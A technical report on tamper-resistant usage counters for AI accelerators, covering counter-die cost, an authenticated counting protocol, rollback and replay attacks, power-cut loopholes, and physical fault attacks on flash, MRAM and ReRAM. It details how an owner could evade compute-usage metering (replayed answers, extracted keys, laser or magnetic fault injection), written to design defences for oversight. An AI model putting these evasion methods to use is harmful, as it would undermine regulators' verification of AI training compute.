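Charge-trap transistors have less margin. With the energy barrier Khan measured, six minutes at 260 °C would cause as much charge loss as ten years at 125 °C. Three 30-second exposures would use about a quarter of those six minutes. Embedded flash has a long record of surviving soldering, since manufacturers routinely program flash microcontrollers before soldering them. A buyer of ReRAM should ask for test results on the exact version, or write the keys after assembly.

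During use, the counter die produces almost no heat but takes on the temperature of its surroundings. NVIDIA bases its data-center estimates on accelerators that draw 2,000 watts. The memory stacks beside the compute dies help limit the temperature, because DRAM leaks faster as it warms and makers generally restrict HBM to around 95 to 105 °C. A counter die in the same area should therefore stay within the retention ratings of 28 nm flash, 110 °C for Cypress's cell and 125 °C for SST's. Intel's densest ReRAM cell, rated to 85 °C, would not be suitable. The die would be cooler on the plastic substrate, which conducts heat much less well than a silicon interposer.

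### Testing and supply

A faulty counter die could spoil an entire package, so the supplier has to find faults before assembly. TSMC tested its active bridge in three stages, and the same sequence would suit a counter die. The supplier would first test the bare die, including its memory cells, charge pumps and serial port. The packaging company would test the link after joining the dies, then test the whole package after final assembly. The initial count and any remaining keys would be written to the memory last.

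郑 cites a TrendForce analyst who says every supplier's HBM must pass performance tests with the AI chip and separate tests in the CoWoS package. A counter die with a few slow connections should be easier to approve than HBM, but the accelerator maker would still need to plan for it well before tape-out.

Who would program the die is less settled. The security-chip supplier could write the keys, as suppliers do for bank cards, or the accelerator maker could write them after assembly. A regulator might want to witness the programming or supply part of the secret, since whoever programs the die could also make a second die with the same identity.

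### What it would cost

The storage cells would take up negligible area even at 40 nm. The charge pumps, controller, encryption circuits and contact pads need much more, but 4 square millimeters should be ample for everything. A 300 mm wafer holds about 15,700 dies of that size with 0.1 mm between them for sawing. If 95% work and a finished wafer costs 4,000 dollars, each good die costs about 27 cents. The assumed wafer price is deliberately high, since plain 40 or 28 nm logic usually costs around 2,000 to 3,000 dollars a wafer.

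| Item | Assumption | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 4,000-dollar wafer, 14,900 good dies | $0.27 |
| Testing and solder bumps | fixed allowance | $1 |
| Placement in the package | fixed allowance | $3 |
| Design, masks and security certification | $20 million over five million accelerators | $4 |
| Packages lost to faulty counter dies | one in 1,000, each worth $10,000 | $10 |
| Total | | about $18 |

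In these illustrative figures, the silicon is the smallest cost. Reducing the loss to one package in 10,000 would halve the total. A production run of 500,000 accelerators would raise the total to about 54 dollars, because fewer units would share the design cost.

Failures in the field could cost about as much again. If the die fails at a rate of ten per billion hours, roughly one accelerator in 2,300 would lose its counter within five years and have to stop. At the 30,000-dollar price assumed earlier, that would add about 13 dollars per accelerator. A second counter die would prevent most of these losses for a few dollars, but the designer would then need a rule for when the two counts disagree.

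Under the earlier assumptions, adding MRAM to the compute die would cost between 20 and 1,200 dollars, with the high figure applying when advanced wafers are scarce. A separate memory die uses none of those wafers. If packaging capacity were the bottleneck instead, each spoiled package would mean a lost sale, and the ten-dollar item in the table would rise to 30 dollars.

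## How can the accelerator tell that a separate counter die is genuine and its count current?

An owner who can reach the wires of a separate counter die could replay an old message, swap the die for another, or cut the link or the power at a chosen moment. Ordinary cryptography can defeat all of these attacks if the two dies share a secret key and the accelerator refuses to run without a valid answer. The accelerator needs no rewritable nonvolatile memory for this. But all protection against rollback then depends on the counter die, and anyone who copies its key can forge the count.

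### A worked protocol

The protocol below counts hours of computing and relies on message authentication codes, which are short values computed from a message and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right code for a new message.

1. In the packaging plant, the compute die generates a random 256-bit key, burns it into its fuses and sends it once to the counter die. The counter die stores the key and sets its count to zero. Both dies then permanently disable their pairing commands.
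2. At each start, the compute die sends the counter die a fresh 128-bit random number. The counter die returns its count, a digest of the latest log entry, and a code computed over the random number, the count and the digest. The compute die calculates the same code and stays locked unless the two match.
3. The compute die compares the count and digest with the newest entry in the log on the owner's drive.
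4. Before each hour of computing, the compute die saves a signed draft of the next log entry to the drive. The entry describes the hour that has just ended and opens the next one.
5. The compute die sends an increment command containing the current count, the draft's digest, a new random number and a code over all three. The counter die checks the code and the count, writes the new count and digest to its memory, and reads them back.
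6. The counter die acknowledges the increment with the new count, the digest and a code that also covers the new random number. Only then does the compute die accept the log entry and unlock the hour.

Each code should also cover a label for the message type, so that an owner cannot send the accelerator's own command back to it as a reply. With 32-byte digests and codes, a message is 84 bytes long and takes 67 microseconds to send on the 10-megabit link described earlier. Storing a digest with every count enlarges the 64-word ring from 2,560 bits to about 19,000, still a small fraction of the die's megabits of flash.

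PCs already use a similar scheme. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Replay Protected Monotonic Counters (RPMC), an industry standard for counters inside the flash chip that holds a PC's firmware. The chip accepts a root key only once and derives a session key from it at each startup. It answers a read request with the requester's random tag, the count and an authentication code computed over both. AMD and Intel processors use these counters to detect rollback of the data that their built-in Trusted Platform Modules store in the same flash chip.

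### Replays, swapped dies and blocked messages

Suppose again that the owner copied the log on Monday, at 400 entries, and wants to restore it on Friday, when the count is 900. The owner also recorded the counter die's answer on Monday and now sends it in place of the true one. The code in that answer covers Monday's random number, but the accelerator has just sent a different number, so the codes don't match and the accelerator stays locked.

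The random number has to be long. If it had only 32 bits, an owner with access to the link could query the counter die 10,000 times a second while the count stood at 400. In about five days, the owner would have a valid answer for every possible random number. With 128 bits, collecting them all would take about 10²⁷ years. The random number generator also has to keep working when the owner controls the chip's voltage and temperature, because a repeated number would make an old answer valid again. The compute die should test the generator at each start and stay locked if the test fails.

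A counter die taken from another accelerator has a different key, so it produces the wrong codes. A blank counter die can't be paired, because the compute die no longer accepts pairing commands. If the owner replaces both dies with another matched pair, the result is a different accelerator, whose signing key does not match the old log.

The owner could also let read requests through but block the increments. The accelerator would then receive no acknowledgment, and the owner could not forge one without the key, so the accelerator would stop at the end of the hour it had already counted.

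AMD's processors did not request a signed count after each increment. Werling and colleagues exploited this by putting a device on the wires that blocked the increment and returned an unsigned success message, which the processor accepted. Intel's processors did request the signed count, and the researchers expect AMD could add the same check through a firmware update.

An owner might hold back a genuine increment command and deliver it later. But the command contains the count at the time it was sent, so the counter die rejects it if the count has since changed. If the count has not changed, the late command raises it without unlocking the accelerator, and the count then includes an hour of computing the owner never got.

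### Power cuts

Suppose hour 900 is ending and the accelerator is about to open hour 901. If the power is cut, what happens depends on how far the update has got.

| When the power fails | Count on the counter die | Newest entry on the drive | What happens at restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| During hour 900 | 900 | 900 | Hour 900 counts in full, but its description is lost |
| After the draft is saved, before the increment | 900 | draft 901 | The accelerator sends the increment again with the same draft |
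| While the counter die is writing | 900 or 901 | draft 901 | The ring still has a valid word, so the row above or below applies |
| After the increment, before the acknowledgment | 901 | draft 901 | The digest matches, so the draft stands and hour 901 counts as used |

In the last case, the owner loses an hour without using it. The accelerator cannot distinguish that case from a power cut halfway through hour 901, so it has to count the full hour as used in both. The log may be one draft ahead of the counter but never behind it. A log that ends at 400 when the count is 900 therefore fails the check, even if there was a power cut.

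The stored digest closes the loophole described earlier, in which an owner crashes the device repeatedly and keeps the preferred version of an entry. An owner could cut the power after the compute die saves draft 901, then delete the draft from the drive. At restart, the accelerator would write a new draft that marks hour 900 as unrecorded. The owner would have two signed versions of entry 901, but only one would match the digest on the counter die. If auditors assume the worst about unrecorded hours, the owner gains nothing by replacing a true description with a blank one.

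Each power cut can hide at most one hour of an accelerator's work. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that is about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. To hide a training run of that size, an owner with 10,000 accelerators would have to cut the power to each about 140 times. The log would show each of those hours as unrecorded.

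### Why a fixed secret is enough

The compute die has to keep the pairing key and a private key for signing the log, which it can derive from the same secret. Neither key ever changes, and a 256-bit secret fits in fuses, whereas an hourly count would quickly use them up. The random number shows that the counter die's response is current, and the compute die doesn't need to keep that number when the power goes off.

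A physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from random manufacturing differences, could replace the fuses. In SRAM, for example, these differences affect whether each cell settles at zero or one when it receives power. A few cells vary from one start to the next, so the circuit needs error correction to produce the same secret each time. The secret isn't stored while the chip is off, which makes it harder to read from a powered-down die.

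The compute die must also enforce the protocol in fixed logic or in firmware that it verifies before running. Otherwise, the owner could load firmware that skips the check.

Apple has sold devices with this division of labor for years. According to Apple's security guide, the Secure Enclave, a protected area of its main processors, has a random number generator and a unique secret in fuses. The Secure Enclave generates that secret during manufacturing, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see it. A separate chip, the Secure Storage Component, communicates with the Secure Enclave through an encrypted and authenticated protocol. In devices released since fall 2020, the separate chip also counts passcode attempts. It advances the count before it checks a passcode, so cutting the power during a check does not give an attacker an uncounted guess.

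Apple's counters have only eight bits and return to zero after a correct passcode, so they could not serve as usage counters. But they show that a processor on an advanced node can rely on a paired chip for protection against rollback, at consumer prices and in very large volumes.

### What a copied key allows

The compute die stores no earlier count, so it can check the count it receives from the counter die only against the log, which the owner controls. Someone with a copy of the key could build a device that responds correctly to every random number and reports whatever count matches an old log. In the protocol above, both dies hold the same key, so copying it from either one is enough. Each die's physical defenses determine how hard the key is to copy from it.

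Public-key signatures would remove one of the two targets. The counter die would sign its answers with a private key and the compute die would hold only the matching public key, so reading the compute die's fuses would not be enough to forge a count. The compute die would still need its own secret to sign the log and authorize increments. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are longer, about 2.4 kilobytes for the smallest version of the ML-DSA standard, but sending one would take only about 2 milliseconds.

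A leaked key can defeat the whole scheme, as research on the PC counters showed. Werling and colleagues found a way to make flash chips from one major maker reveal the session key. A device on the wires could then report any count. The Intel processors they tested derived the session key from the same fixed input at every start, so one leaked key kept working. A random input would have forced an attacker to obtain a new key after each start.

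The replay-protected storage in eMMC modules relies on a single key shared with the processor, but *Keyless Entry* (2025) reports a physical attack that wrote arbitrary data to this storage on one module without the key. The counter die therefore has to protect the circuit that checks authentication codes as well as the key.

A third weakness in RPMC is that the standard does not define what happens when a counter reaches its maximum. Chips from all three makers tested by Werling and colleagues went back to zero, after four to six weeks of continuous increments. A usage counter should refuse any increment beyond its maximum. Otherwise, someone with the key could reset the genuine die and leave no trace in the count.

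When each pair of dies has its own key, a leaked key compromises only one accelerator. Regular reports limit the damage further. If a regulator receives a signed count every month, an owner with a forged counter can hide only the use since the last report, because a count lower than the last one reported would contradict that report.

### When the counter is missing or broken

The accelerator cannot tell a broken counter die from a blocked one. The safest response to either is to stay locked, since the owner could otherwise avoid the count by cutting a wire.

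Locking would cause little disruption if failures were isolated. At the rate assumed earlier, ten failures per billion hours, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would average about 0.2 counter failures in 54 days. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in that length of time while training Llama 3 on a cluster of about that size, so data centers already have to work around far more frequent faults.

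A fault shared by many counter dies would be much worse. A firmware bug or a bad production batch could lock 100,000 accelerators at once, leaving $3 billion of hardware idle at the price assumed earlier. That risk would also make the counter an attractive target for sabotage.

A grace period would let the accelerator run for a limited time without its counter, but the accelerator has nowhere to record how much of that time the owner has used. An owner could block the counter, compute until the grace period ended, restart and repeat. Burning a fuse for each grace period would limit the number, perhaps to ten over the accelerator's life. Alternatively, a regulator could sign a temporary permit at each start, as in Petrie's fallback for chips without memory. This would work better if many counters failed at once, because the regulator could see how many accelerators were running without counters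 and for how long.

If the accelerator counted days instead of hours, it could run for up to a day after losing its counter. But each unplanned power cut would add an average of half a day of unused time to the log. With 20 cuts a year, the log would overstate use by about 240 hours, or 2.7% of the year, compared with 10 hours under hourly counting.

A second counter die, the backup suggested earlier, would create a new way to roll back the count. An owner could disconnect the first die at 900, run on the second until it reached 2,000, then destroy the second and reconnect the first. To prevent this, the compute die should burn a fuse when it stops using a counter die and never accept that die again. While both dies work, their counts should differ by at most one, and the accelerator should use the higher one.

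Some agreements might let an accelerator keep running with no valid record. This could work if inspectors had a complete list of accelerators and treated a missing record as a breach. It would not work for licensing, because the regulator relies on the chip to stop when its allowance runs out.

Seven of the nine PCs that Werling and colleagues tested detected a rollback to an old flash image, discarded the stored security data, and started from an empty state. This protects a PC user's secrets, but a usage counter that reset to zero after an attack would give the owner what the attack was meant to achieve.

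### What existing standards cover

The closest certification standard is PP-0117, a protection profile, which lists the threats a type of product must resist to earn a security certificate. Eurosmart, a digital security industry association, wrote it for secure subsystems built into larger chips. Eurosmart (2023) called the lack of such a profile a major barrier to adoption. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2023), certified the current version until December 2033. The profile requires products to withstand attackers with "high attack potential", the type a usage counter would face.

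Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of external memory. One kind, passive memory, has no security functions of its own, even if it shares a package with the main chip. A secure subsystem that uses passive memory must therefore store an "irreversibility anchor" inside itself. This anchor is a reference to the memory's current content that persists across restarts. The requirement would be hard to meet in an accelerator without rewritable nonvolatile memory.

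Secure memory has its own protections and is part of the certified product. The manufacturer links it to the subsystem with a unique binding key in a trustworthy production environment, much like the pairing step above. The profile covers replayed commands, restored content, and replacement of the memory with a blank one or one from another unit.

The profile is less clear about whether the anchor may sit on the memory die. Its formal objective requires an anchor somewhere in the certified product, which includes the memory, but the explanation below that objective assigns the task to the subsystem on the main chip. A counter die's designer would need to settle this with the certification body early. The profile also lets each product's developer choose how the product responds to a detected rollback, so a regulator would have to specify the locking rule separately.

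The same profile covers integrated SIMs, which build the function of a phone's SIM card into its main processor. Eurosmart lists SIMs among the profile's intended uses, alongside payments and digital identities. Like the accelerator, an integrated SIM made on an advanced process needs protected, changeable data on a die without embedded flash. An accelerator maker could therefore use evaluation methods and suppliers from an established market.

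Designers could use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for messages between the dies. It became an international standard in February as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF, an industry group, develops SPDM with contributors including NVIDIA, AMD and Google. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* describes how one device sends another a unique challenge, which the second signs with a private key. The first device verifies the signature through a chain of certificates or with a public key that the manufacturer installed in advance. The installed key is simpler for two permanently paired dies.

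SPDM can also authenticate both devices and set up an encrypted session. The recommended method does both at once, according to *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026), which applies the standard to PC firmware. An older method that authenticates in a separate exchange is now deprecated. Version 1.4 of SPDM, published in May 2025, added algorithms intended to resist quantum computers. In December 2025, DMTF also released an authorization standard that lets a device check whether a requester may use a protected function (DMTF, *Newsletter December 2025*, 2025). The standard could restrict who may change a counter's settings.

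SPDM establishes which die is answering and protects the messages in transit. The designer still has to define the count, the acknowledgment and how to recover from power cuts. The specification explicitly leaves policy decisions, such as whether to lock the accelerator, to others.

UCIe could carry these messages. Version 2.0 introduced a common transport for management traffic, according to Electronic Design's *UCIe 3.0*. Version 3.0, released in August 2025, standardized early firmware downloads over that transport. The UCIe Consortium has a working group on manageability and security, but it seems to leave any counter to the chip designer.

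Version 3.0 also adds an emergency shutdown signal that reaches the whole system at once. A counter die could use it to stop the accelerator, but an owner could block the signal by cutting the wire. The accelerator should therefore run only while it has a valid acknowledgment.

### Research on chiplet authentication

Most recent research on chiplet authentication addresses counterfeit or malicious parts from the supply chain. *SAFE-SiP* (2025) checks a chiplet's origin without revealing the supplier's signature to the companies that make and assemble the package. *AuthenTree* (2025) spreads the check across several chiplets and compares its overhead with that of SAFE-SiP and two earlier schemes, SECT-HI and PQC-HI. Its own figures come from simulation and circuit synthesis, not finished chips.

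| Scheme | Time to authenticate | Added area |
|---|---|---|
| SECT-HI | 280 milliseconds | 5.11 mm² |
| PQC-HI | 1 to 10 milliseconds | not given in mm² |
| SAFE-SiP | about 1 microsecond | 0.0996 mm² |
| AuthenTree | under 1 microsecond | 0.0071 mm² |

The differences in speed hardly matter for a counter that the accelerator consults at startup and once an hour. Area matters more on the counter die, where SECT-HI alone would exceed the 4 square millimeters allowed earlier for the whole die. *InterPUF* (2026) puts physical unclonable functions in the interposer, so most of the overhead is added once per package instead of on every chiplet. It reports a fixed overhead of less than 1%.

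These schemes check which die is present, but an attacker could still replay an old answer recorded from a genuine die, so a counter also needs the random number and signed acknowledgment described above. Authentication also doesn't show that a die is uncompromised. *SAFE-SiP* explicitly excludes detecting compromised chiplets, so a counter die with a hidden reset command would pass.

Williams, Nabeel and colleagues make a broader version of this objection in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026). They argue that a dedicated security chiplet is not enough if its manufacturer is untrusted, and that it can monitor only the traffic other parts send it. They propose putting the security circuits in an active interposer, which a trusted factory could make at 65 or 90 nm. Chiplets would have to communicate through the interposer, so they could not bypass its checks. In a simulated 64-core processor, checking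 memory traffic this way reduced performance by about 4% on average.

A 4% loss would be a serious drawback for an accelerator, and a counter does not need to inspect every memory request. But the objection about visibility applies to any separate counter die, because the counter can protect the number it receives while the compute die still controls when to send an increment. A regulator would therefore have to inspect the metering circuit on the compute die as well as the counter.

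## How well does a stored count resist physical tampering?

Researchers have changed stored bits in flash, MRAM and ReRAM by physical means, sometimes while the chip had no power. Most of these changes are random or flip bits in only one direction, and a counter can encode its value so that they almost always produce an invalid word instead of a lower count. Attacks on the circuits that read and update the count are harder to rule out, as is theft of the key that authenticates it.

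### Reading a key and changing a count

The memory only has to stop the owner from lowering the count and then continuing to use the accelerator. It does not have to keep the count secret, because the owner knows roughly how long the accelerator has run and the regulator is supposed to see the number. Much of chip security, by contrast, concerns secrets such as a bank card's key, because anyone who copies the key can imitate the card.

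An attacker can extract a key using a method that destroys the chip. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) read one-time-programmable bits this way with a focused ion beam, an instrument chipmakers use to find faults. Their employer, the security company IOActive (2025), identifies the chip as Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller and says the attack takes days with the right laboratory equipment. The researchers read the bits but did not change them.

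Keys still need protection when the counter is on a separate die. An owner has more reason to destroy the counter die to read its key than the compute die, because they could wire in an imitation counter, whereas the accelerator no longer works without its compute die. Some memories also leak keys during normal use. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (Tisha and Guin, 2025) describes an attack on commercial MRAM chips that recovered a key from just 15 recordings of power consumption during reads.

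A tamper-resistant device is very hard to alter. A tamper-evident one shows traces of alteration that an inspector can find, and a tamper-responding one detects an attack and acts, for example by erasing its keys. Tamper evidence may be enough for the inspection-based approach that Ansari favors. A licensing scheme needs tamper resistance or response, because the accelerator could run for months before anyone inspects it.

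### Flash

Light, X-rays and heat can all drive electrons out of a floating gate. In *Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks*, Grandamme, Tissot and colleagues (2024) used an infrared laser to change individual flash bits in an unpowered 32-bit microcontroller. The laser heated a spot larger than one cell, but the heat was strongest at the center. The bits changed in only one direction, because a laser can remove charge from a floating gate but cannot put it back. On this chip, losing charge turned a 0 into a 1, but some manufacturers use the opposite convention.

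Each cell in that microcontroller covered about 0.8 square micrometers, 16 times the area of a 28 nm SuperFlash cell, so a spot of the same size would heat many more cells at 28 nm. A focused X-ray beam can be more precise. Maingault (2018) used one to erase single flash cells, at nodes down to 90 nm, and to alter a program that checks a PIN. No public result of this kind seems to exist at 28 nm.

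Equipment for fault attacks varies widely in price. *SoK* (2025), an introduction to these attacks, describes a first laser experiment that caused random errors with a 30-dollar flashgun and an 8-dollar laser pointer. Researchers have also targeted a single transistor with a million-dollar X-ray beam.

According to Tisha and Guin, Schink and colleagues found that a well-timed electrical disturbance could stop a microcontroller from erasing its flash during startup. In a counter, a skipped erase would leave old, lower counts in place, which is harmless as long as the controller uses the highest valid count. But new data written over old data would be unreadable, so the controller should confirm that a block is blank before reusing it.

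### MRAM and magnets

A magnet can affect MRAM through an unopened package, even when the power is off. *Attack resilient architecture to replace embedded Flash with STTRAM in homogeneous IoTs* (2016) explains that a steady field flips only bits magnetized against it, while an alternating field does more damage. But a steady field at an angle to the cell's preferred axis makes flips easier in both directions, so a designer should not rely on bits flipping in only one direction.

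In *Investigation of Magnetic Field Attacks on Commercial Magneto-Resistive Random Access Memory*, Holst, Jang and Ghosh found that errors increased in proportion to the field from a rare-earth magnet. Tisha and Guin report that Ahmed and colleagues more recently corrupted data in a commercial 40 nm STT-MRAM with moderate fields.

Manufacturers state magnetic immunity in oersteds, and the Earth's field is about half an oersted. TSMC reported in 2019 that its 22 nm MRAM could withstand a field of more than 1,100 oersteds for ten years at 25 °C with about one bit in a million flipping. A strong disc magnet can exceed that field at close range. With a magnetic shield in the package, the memory withstood 3,500 oersteds from such a magnet for about 80 hours, with fewer than one error per million bits.

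The shield makes a large difference because retention falls steeply as the field increases. In a simple model, a field *H* directly opposed to a cell's magnetization reduces its energy barrier to

*E* × (1 − *H*/*H*ₖ)²,

where *H*ₖ is the field that would flip the cell immediately. Take the 1.97-electronvolt barrier from the earlier retention example and assume that the cell just meets the 1,100-oersted limit. *H*ₖ is then about 6,900 oersteds, and the mean time to flip at the limit is ten million years. At 3,500 oersteds without a shield, it would be about a tenth of a second.

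A shield is a layer of soft magnetic metal that carries the field around the die, and it stops helping once the metal saturates. It can protect against accidental exposure and many handheld magnets, but an owner with a laboratory magnet could overwhelm it. Even hospital MRI scanners commonly produce 15,000 or 30,000 oersteds.

Manufacturers' assurances mostly concern accidental exposure to magnetic fields. *Impact of external magnetic fields on STT-MRAM* (Dieny et al., 2024) concludes that the memory's immunity is sufficient for most uses once the chip is on a circuit board. Avalanche Technology's *3 Key Things to know about STT-MRAM* says that even aerospace parts need no shield. Slides by GlobalFoundries/CEA-Leti (2017) rate the immunity needed as high for smart cards and medium for cars and microcontrollers. A usage counter needs at least as much immunity as a smart card, because its holder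 may be the attacker.

A strong magnet is a poor way to lower a count because its field covers the whole array. The field would damage the keys and firmware along with the count, and the accelerator would probably stop working.

Disturbing the power supply is a more precise way to tamper. In *When Faults Don't Vanish*, Sapui, Pal and Tahoori (2026) disturbed the supply of a commercial STT-MRAM chip during writes, using a board-level tool and without opening the chip. The wrong bits persisted through restarts until the next clean write. Each disturbance typically corrupted one to four neighboring bytes, and writes from parallel to antiparallel were up to three times more vulnerable than the reverse. The researchers used these errors to recover an encryption key.

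In the earlier protocol, the controller would detect a failed write when it read the word back, so an attacker would have to corrupt that reading too.

### ReRAM and one-time bits

Petryk and colleagues showed that lasers can also flip bits in hafnium oxide ReRAM cells. Kumar and colleagues tested tantalum oxide cells with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and repeated reads, and found that high-resistance cells were much easier to disturb than low-resistance ones. Tisha and Guin summarize both experiments. A designer could choose an encoding in which a drop in resistance raises the count, but prolonged heat can also thin a filament and raise its resistance, which could lower the count. Designers therefore cannot safely rule out changes in either direction.

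*NeuroHammer* (2021) describes another risk, in which repeated writes to some cells heat neighboring cells until those cells flip. Its evidence comes from simulations of a crossbar, a dense grid of cells. Tisha and Guin say that hardware prototypes confirmed the effect, but the *NeuroHammer* abstract mentions only simulation. The attack matters little for a counter if the controller accepts only authenticated increments, because the owner then cannot choose which cells to write or how often.

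A blown fuse or a broken oxide is permanent, unlike a charge-trap bit. An attacker could use a focused ion beam to try to rewire the circuit around a permanent bit, but Grandamme and colleagues call such editing expensive, destructive and difficult. If each bit represents one hour of use, each successful edit hides only one hour.

It may be easier to make the chip misread a permanent bit than to change it. A laser can corrupt data as it leaves the memory without altering the cell. *Security through Transparency* reports five successful attacks on the RP2350, a chip with dedicated defenses against such disturbances. The attacks re-enabled disabled processor cores and debugging ports, and ran unverified firmware. In an accelerator, such firmware could ignore even a permanent count.

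### Encodings that expose damage

The simplest protective encoding stores each bit in two cells with opposite values, as 01 or 10. Damage that leaves both cells with the same value produces 00 or 11, which the controller rejects. The controller has to read each cell separately, because a circuit that only compares the two would return a value even for a damaged pair. If an attacker randomized every cell, each pair would have a 50% chance of looking valid, and a 28-bit count would pass about once in 268 million attempts.

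Complementary storage doubles the number of cells. A Berger code, the zero-counting check described earlier for charge-trap transistors, protects a 28-bit count against one-way damage with only five extra cells. The example below uses a four-bit count of 9, or 1001, followed by three bits that record its number of zeros. A discharged cell reads as 1, so damage can only turn a 0 into a 1.

| Stored bits | Count | Actual zeros | Recorded zeros | Result |
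|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 010 | 9 | 2 | 2 | accepted |
| 1011 010 | 11 | 1 | 2 | rejected |
| 1001 011 | 9 | 2 | 3 | rejected |
| 1011 011 | 11 | 1 | 3 | rejected |
| 1000 011 | 8 | 3 | 3 | accepted |

The last row is a valid lower count, but an attacker would have to discharge one cell and recharge another to reach it from 9.

The code is much weaker if damage can flip bits both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Nine of the 128 possible seven-bit patterns are valid counts below 9, so a random pattern would lower a count of 9 about 7% of the time. MRAM and ReRAM counters therefore need a message authentication code, which the counter die computes with its secret key and stores beside the count. A random pattern would match a 64-bit authentication code about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts.

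An authentication code doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an old word exactly, but the attacker would need to know the old pattern and set each cell to a chosen value. None of the experiments above did this.

Suitable encryption helps protect the count, even though the count is not secret, because changing any stored bit then scrambles the decrypted word unpredictably. Without encryption, an attacker who found the cell for the highest bit would know which cell to change. If the count is encrypted, the zero-counting check must cover the encrypted bits in the cells, because one-way damage to those bits can change the decrypted count in either direction.

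If the accelerator stops at the second invalid word, as described earlier, an attacker can set an hourly count back by only one hour per attack, which would hardly be worth the effort of opening a package. Without that rule, an attacker could set the count back by 63 hours by wiping 63 of the 64 words in the ring.

### Sensors, shields and spare copies

Certified security chips combine such checks with sensors. Infineon's *IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11/R11/M11 Security Target Lite* (2025) describes a controller that monitors voltage, temperature, clock frequency and light. The controller runs two processors in lockstep to catch errors in either one. It encrypts its memory and protects the stored data with an error-detection code of at least 28 bits. An alarm triggers a security reset.

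A usage counter needs a stricter response to a tamper alarm than a reset, because a reset would let the owner keep trying to tamper with it. The chip could burn a one-time-programmable bit at each alarm and lock permanently after a set number of alarms. That number should be high enough that false alarms from ordinary power faults don't disable honest owners' accelerators.

Sensors can become outdated. Infineon notes that a grid of light sensors that blocks today's lasers, for example, might miss a future laser with a smaller spot. It therefore considers digital error detection the more durable defense. Ordinary attack tests rarely exercise that detection because the sensors usually block the attack first, so Infineon defined separate tests for it.

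Grandamme and Bossuet point out in *Laser Fault Injection on power off devices* that sensors also don't work while the chip is off. A battery could keep them running, but it would eventually need replacing. Without a battery, the chip has to find any damage when it starts.

A few extra memory cells could passively record tampering. In MRAM, a designer could give these cells a lower energy barrier and magnetize half of them in each direction. A strong magnet would flip some of them before it disturbed the count, and the chip would detect the change at its next start. An attacker with a focused laser could avoid these cells, so they would help mainly against magnets and ovens.

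Many security chips have a mesh of fine metal wires over the circuits that triggers an alarm if someone cuts it. The mesh covers only the front of the die, and an infrared laser can reach the circuits through the silicon at the back. Redundant copies of the count help if they are far enough apart that one laser spot cannot reach more than one copy. The two halves of a complementary pair should be close together, so that one spot is likely to damage both in the same way.

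### On the compute die or beside it

A counter on the compute die has no external wires to intercept, and an owner who damages the die loses the accelerator. But current accelerator dies are mounted face down with their backs against the cooler, so an attacker with an infrared laser might need to remove only the cooler and any lid to reach the back of the die. TSMC's A16 process should make a laser attack harder because it puts wiring on both sides of the transistors.

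A separate counter die needs the authentication protocol to protect its link. But because the die runs cool, the package maker can cover its back with metal or opaque resin, and could also add a magnetic shield without obstructing the cooling of the compute dies.

Tamper resistance also depends on where the counter die sits. If it is on the interposer, its wires run beneath or between expensive dies, and an attacker trying to reach them could easily break connections to the memory stacks. If it is on the cheaper substrate, an attacker could remove it without harming anything else, so the design would rely more on the pairing key.

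The greatest advantage of a separate die is that manufacturers already mass-produce suitable security chips. Semiconductor For You reported that Infineon expected its 28 nm security technology to be in a billion devices by spring 2025. A counter on a 3 nm compute die would need a new security design and evaluation, and much of that work would have to be repeated at the next node.

### What certified chips offer

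Laboratories evaluate these chips under Common Criteria, the international standard. Its evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thorough the evaluation is. A plus sign means the product also met some requirements beyond its level. Resistance to attack has a separate scale, whose highest level, AVA_VAN.5, is for attackers with high attack potential.

BSI (2025) certified Infineon's TEGRION SLC21 controller at EAL6+ until July 2030. Infineon supplies it both packaged and as a bare die, so an accelerator maker could mount the die directly. Infineon (2026) announced the same certification level for its 28 nm SLI22, a version for cars. The sec-certs database (2026) lists an EAL5 certificate for STMicroelectronics' ST33K1M5, valid until July 2031.

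Chips with MRAM can also pass high-level security evaluation. Tiempo Secure (2024) says its security processor passed EAL5+ testing, including AVA_VAN.5, on GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process with embedded MRAM. The evaluators evidently did not consider magnetic storage a disqualifying weakness, though the result doesn't show that the memory can withstand every magnet.

Memory on a separate die also has a precedent. Applus+'s *Security evaluation on chip applied advanced attack methods* describes TrustME, a security chip with an independent flash module from the memory maker Winbond. Evaluators certified both the module and the combined product, and the laboratory had to build a new test setup to meet the EAL5+ requirements. Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Augmentation Package* (2020) extends the usual security-chip profile to external nonvolatile memory, so a two-die counter could build on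 existing work.

A certificate covers one version of a product, used as its documentation specifies. An accelerator maker would therefore need to have the counter firmware and the assembled package evaluated as well. BSI limits each certificate to five years because attack methods improve, and it recommends regular reassessment, for example every year. A counter die inside a package is hard to replace if a reassessment finds a weakness.

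The SLC21's certificate also has limited international recognition. European countries in a mutual recognition agreement accept it at its full level, but the wider international arrangement recognizes it only up to EAL2. A treaty partner outside the European agreement might want its own laboratory to repeat the tests.

### An owner with thousands of identical units

Smart-card evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack partly by how many sample chips it uses up. That makes sense for a thief with one stolen card, but an owner with 10,000 accelerators could use up 100 for practice and lose only 1% of them. Practice would cost even less if the counter used a standard security die that anyone could buy for a dollar or two. A certificate also doesn't show how well the chip would withstand a state laboratory that worked on it for years, perhaps with help from someone who knew the design.

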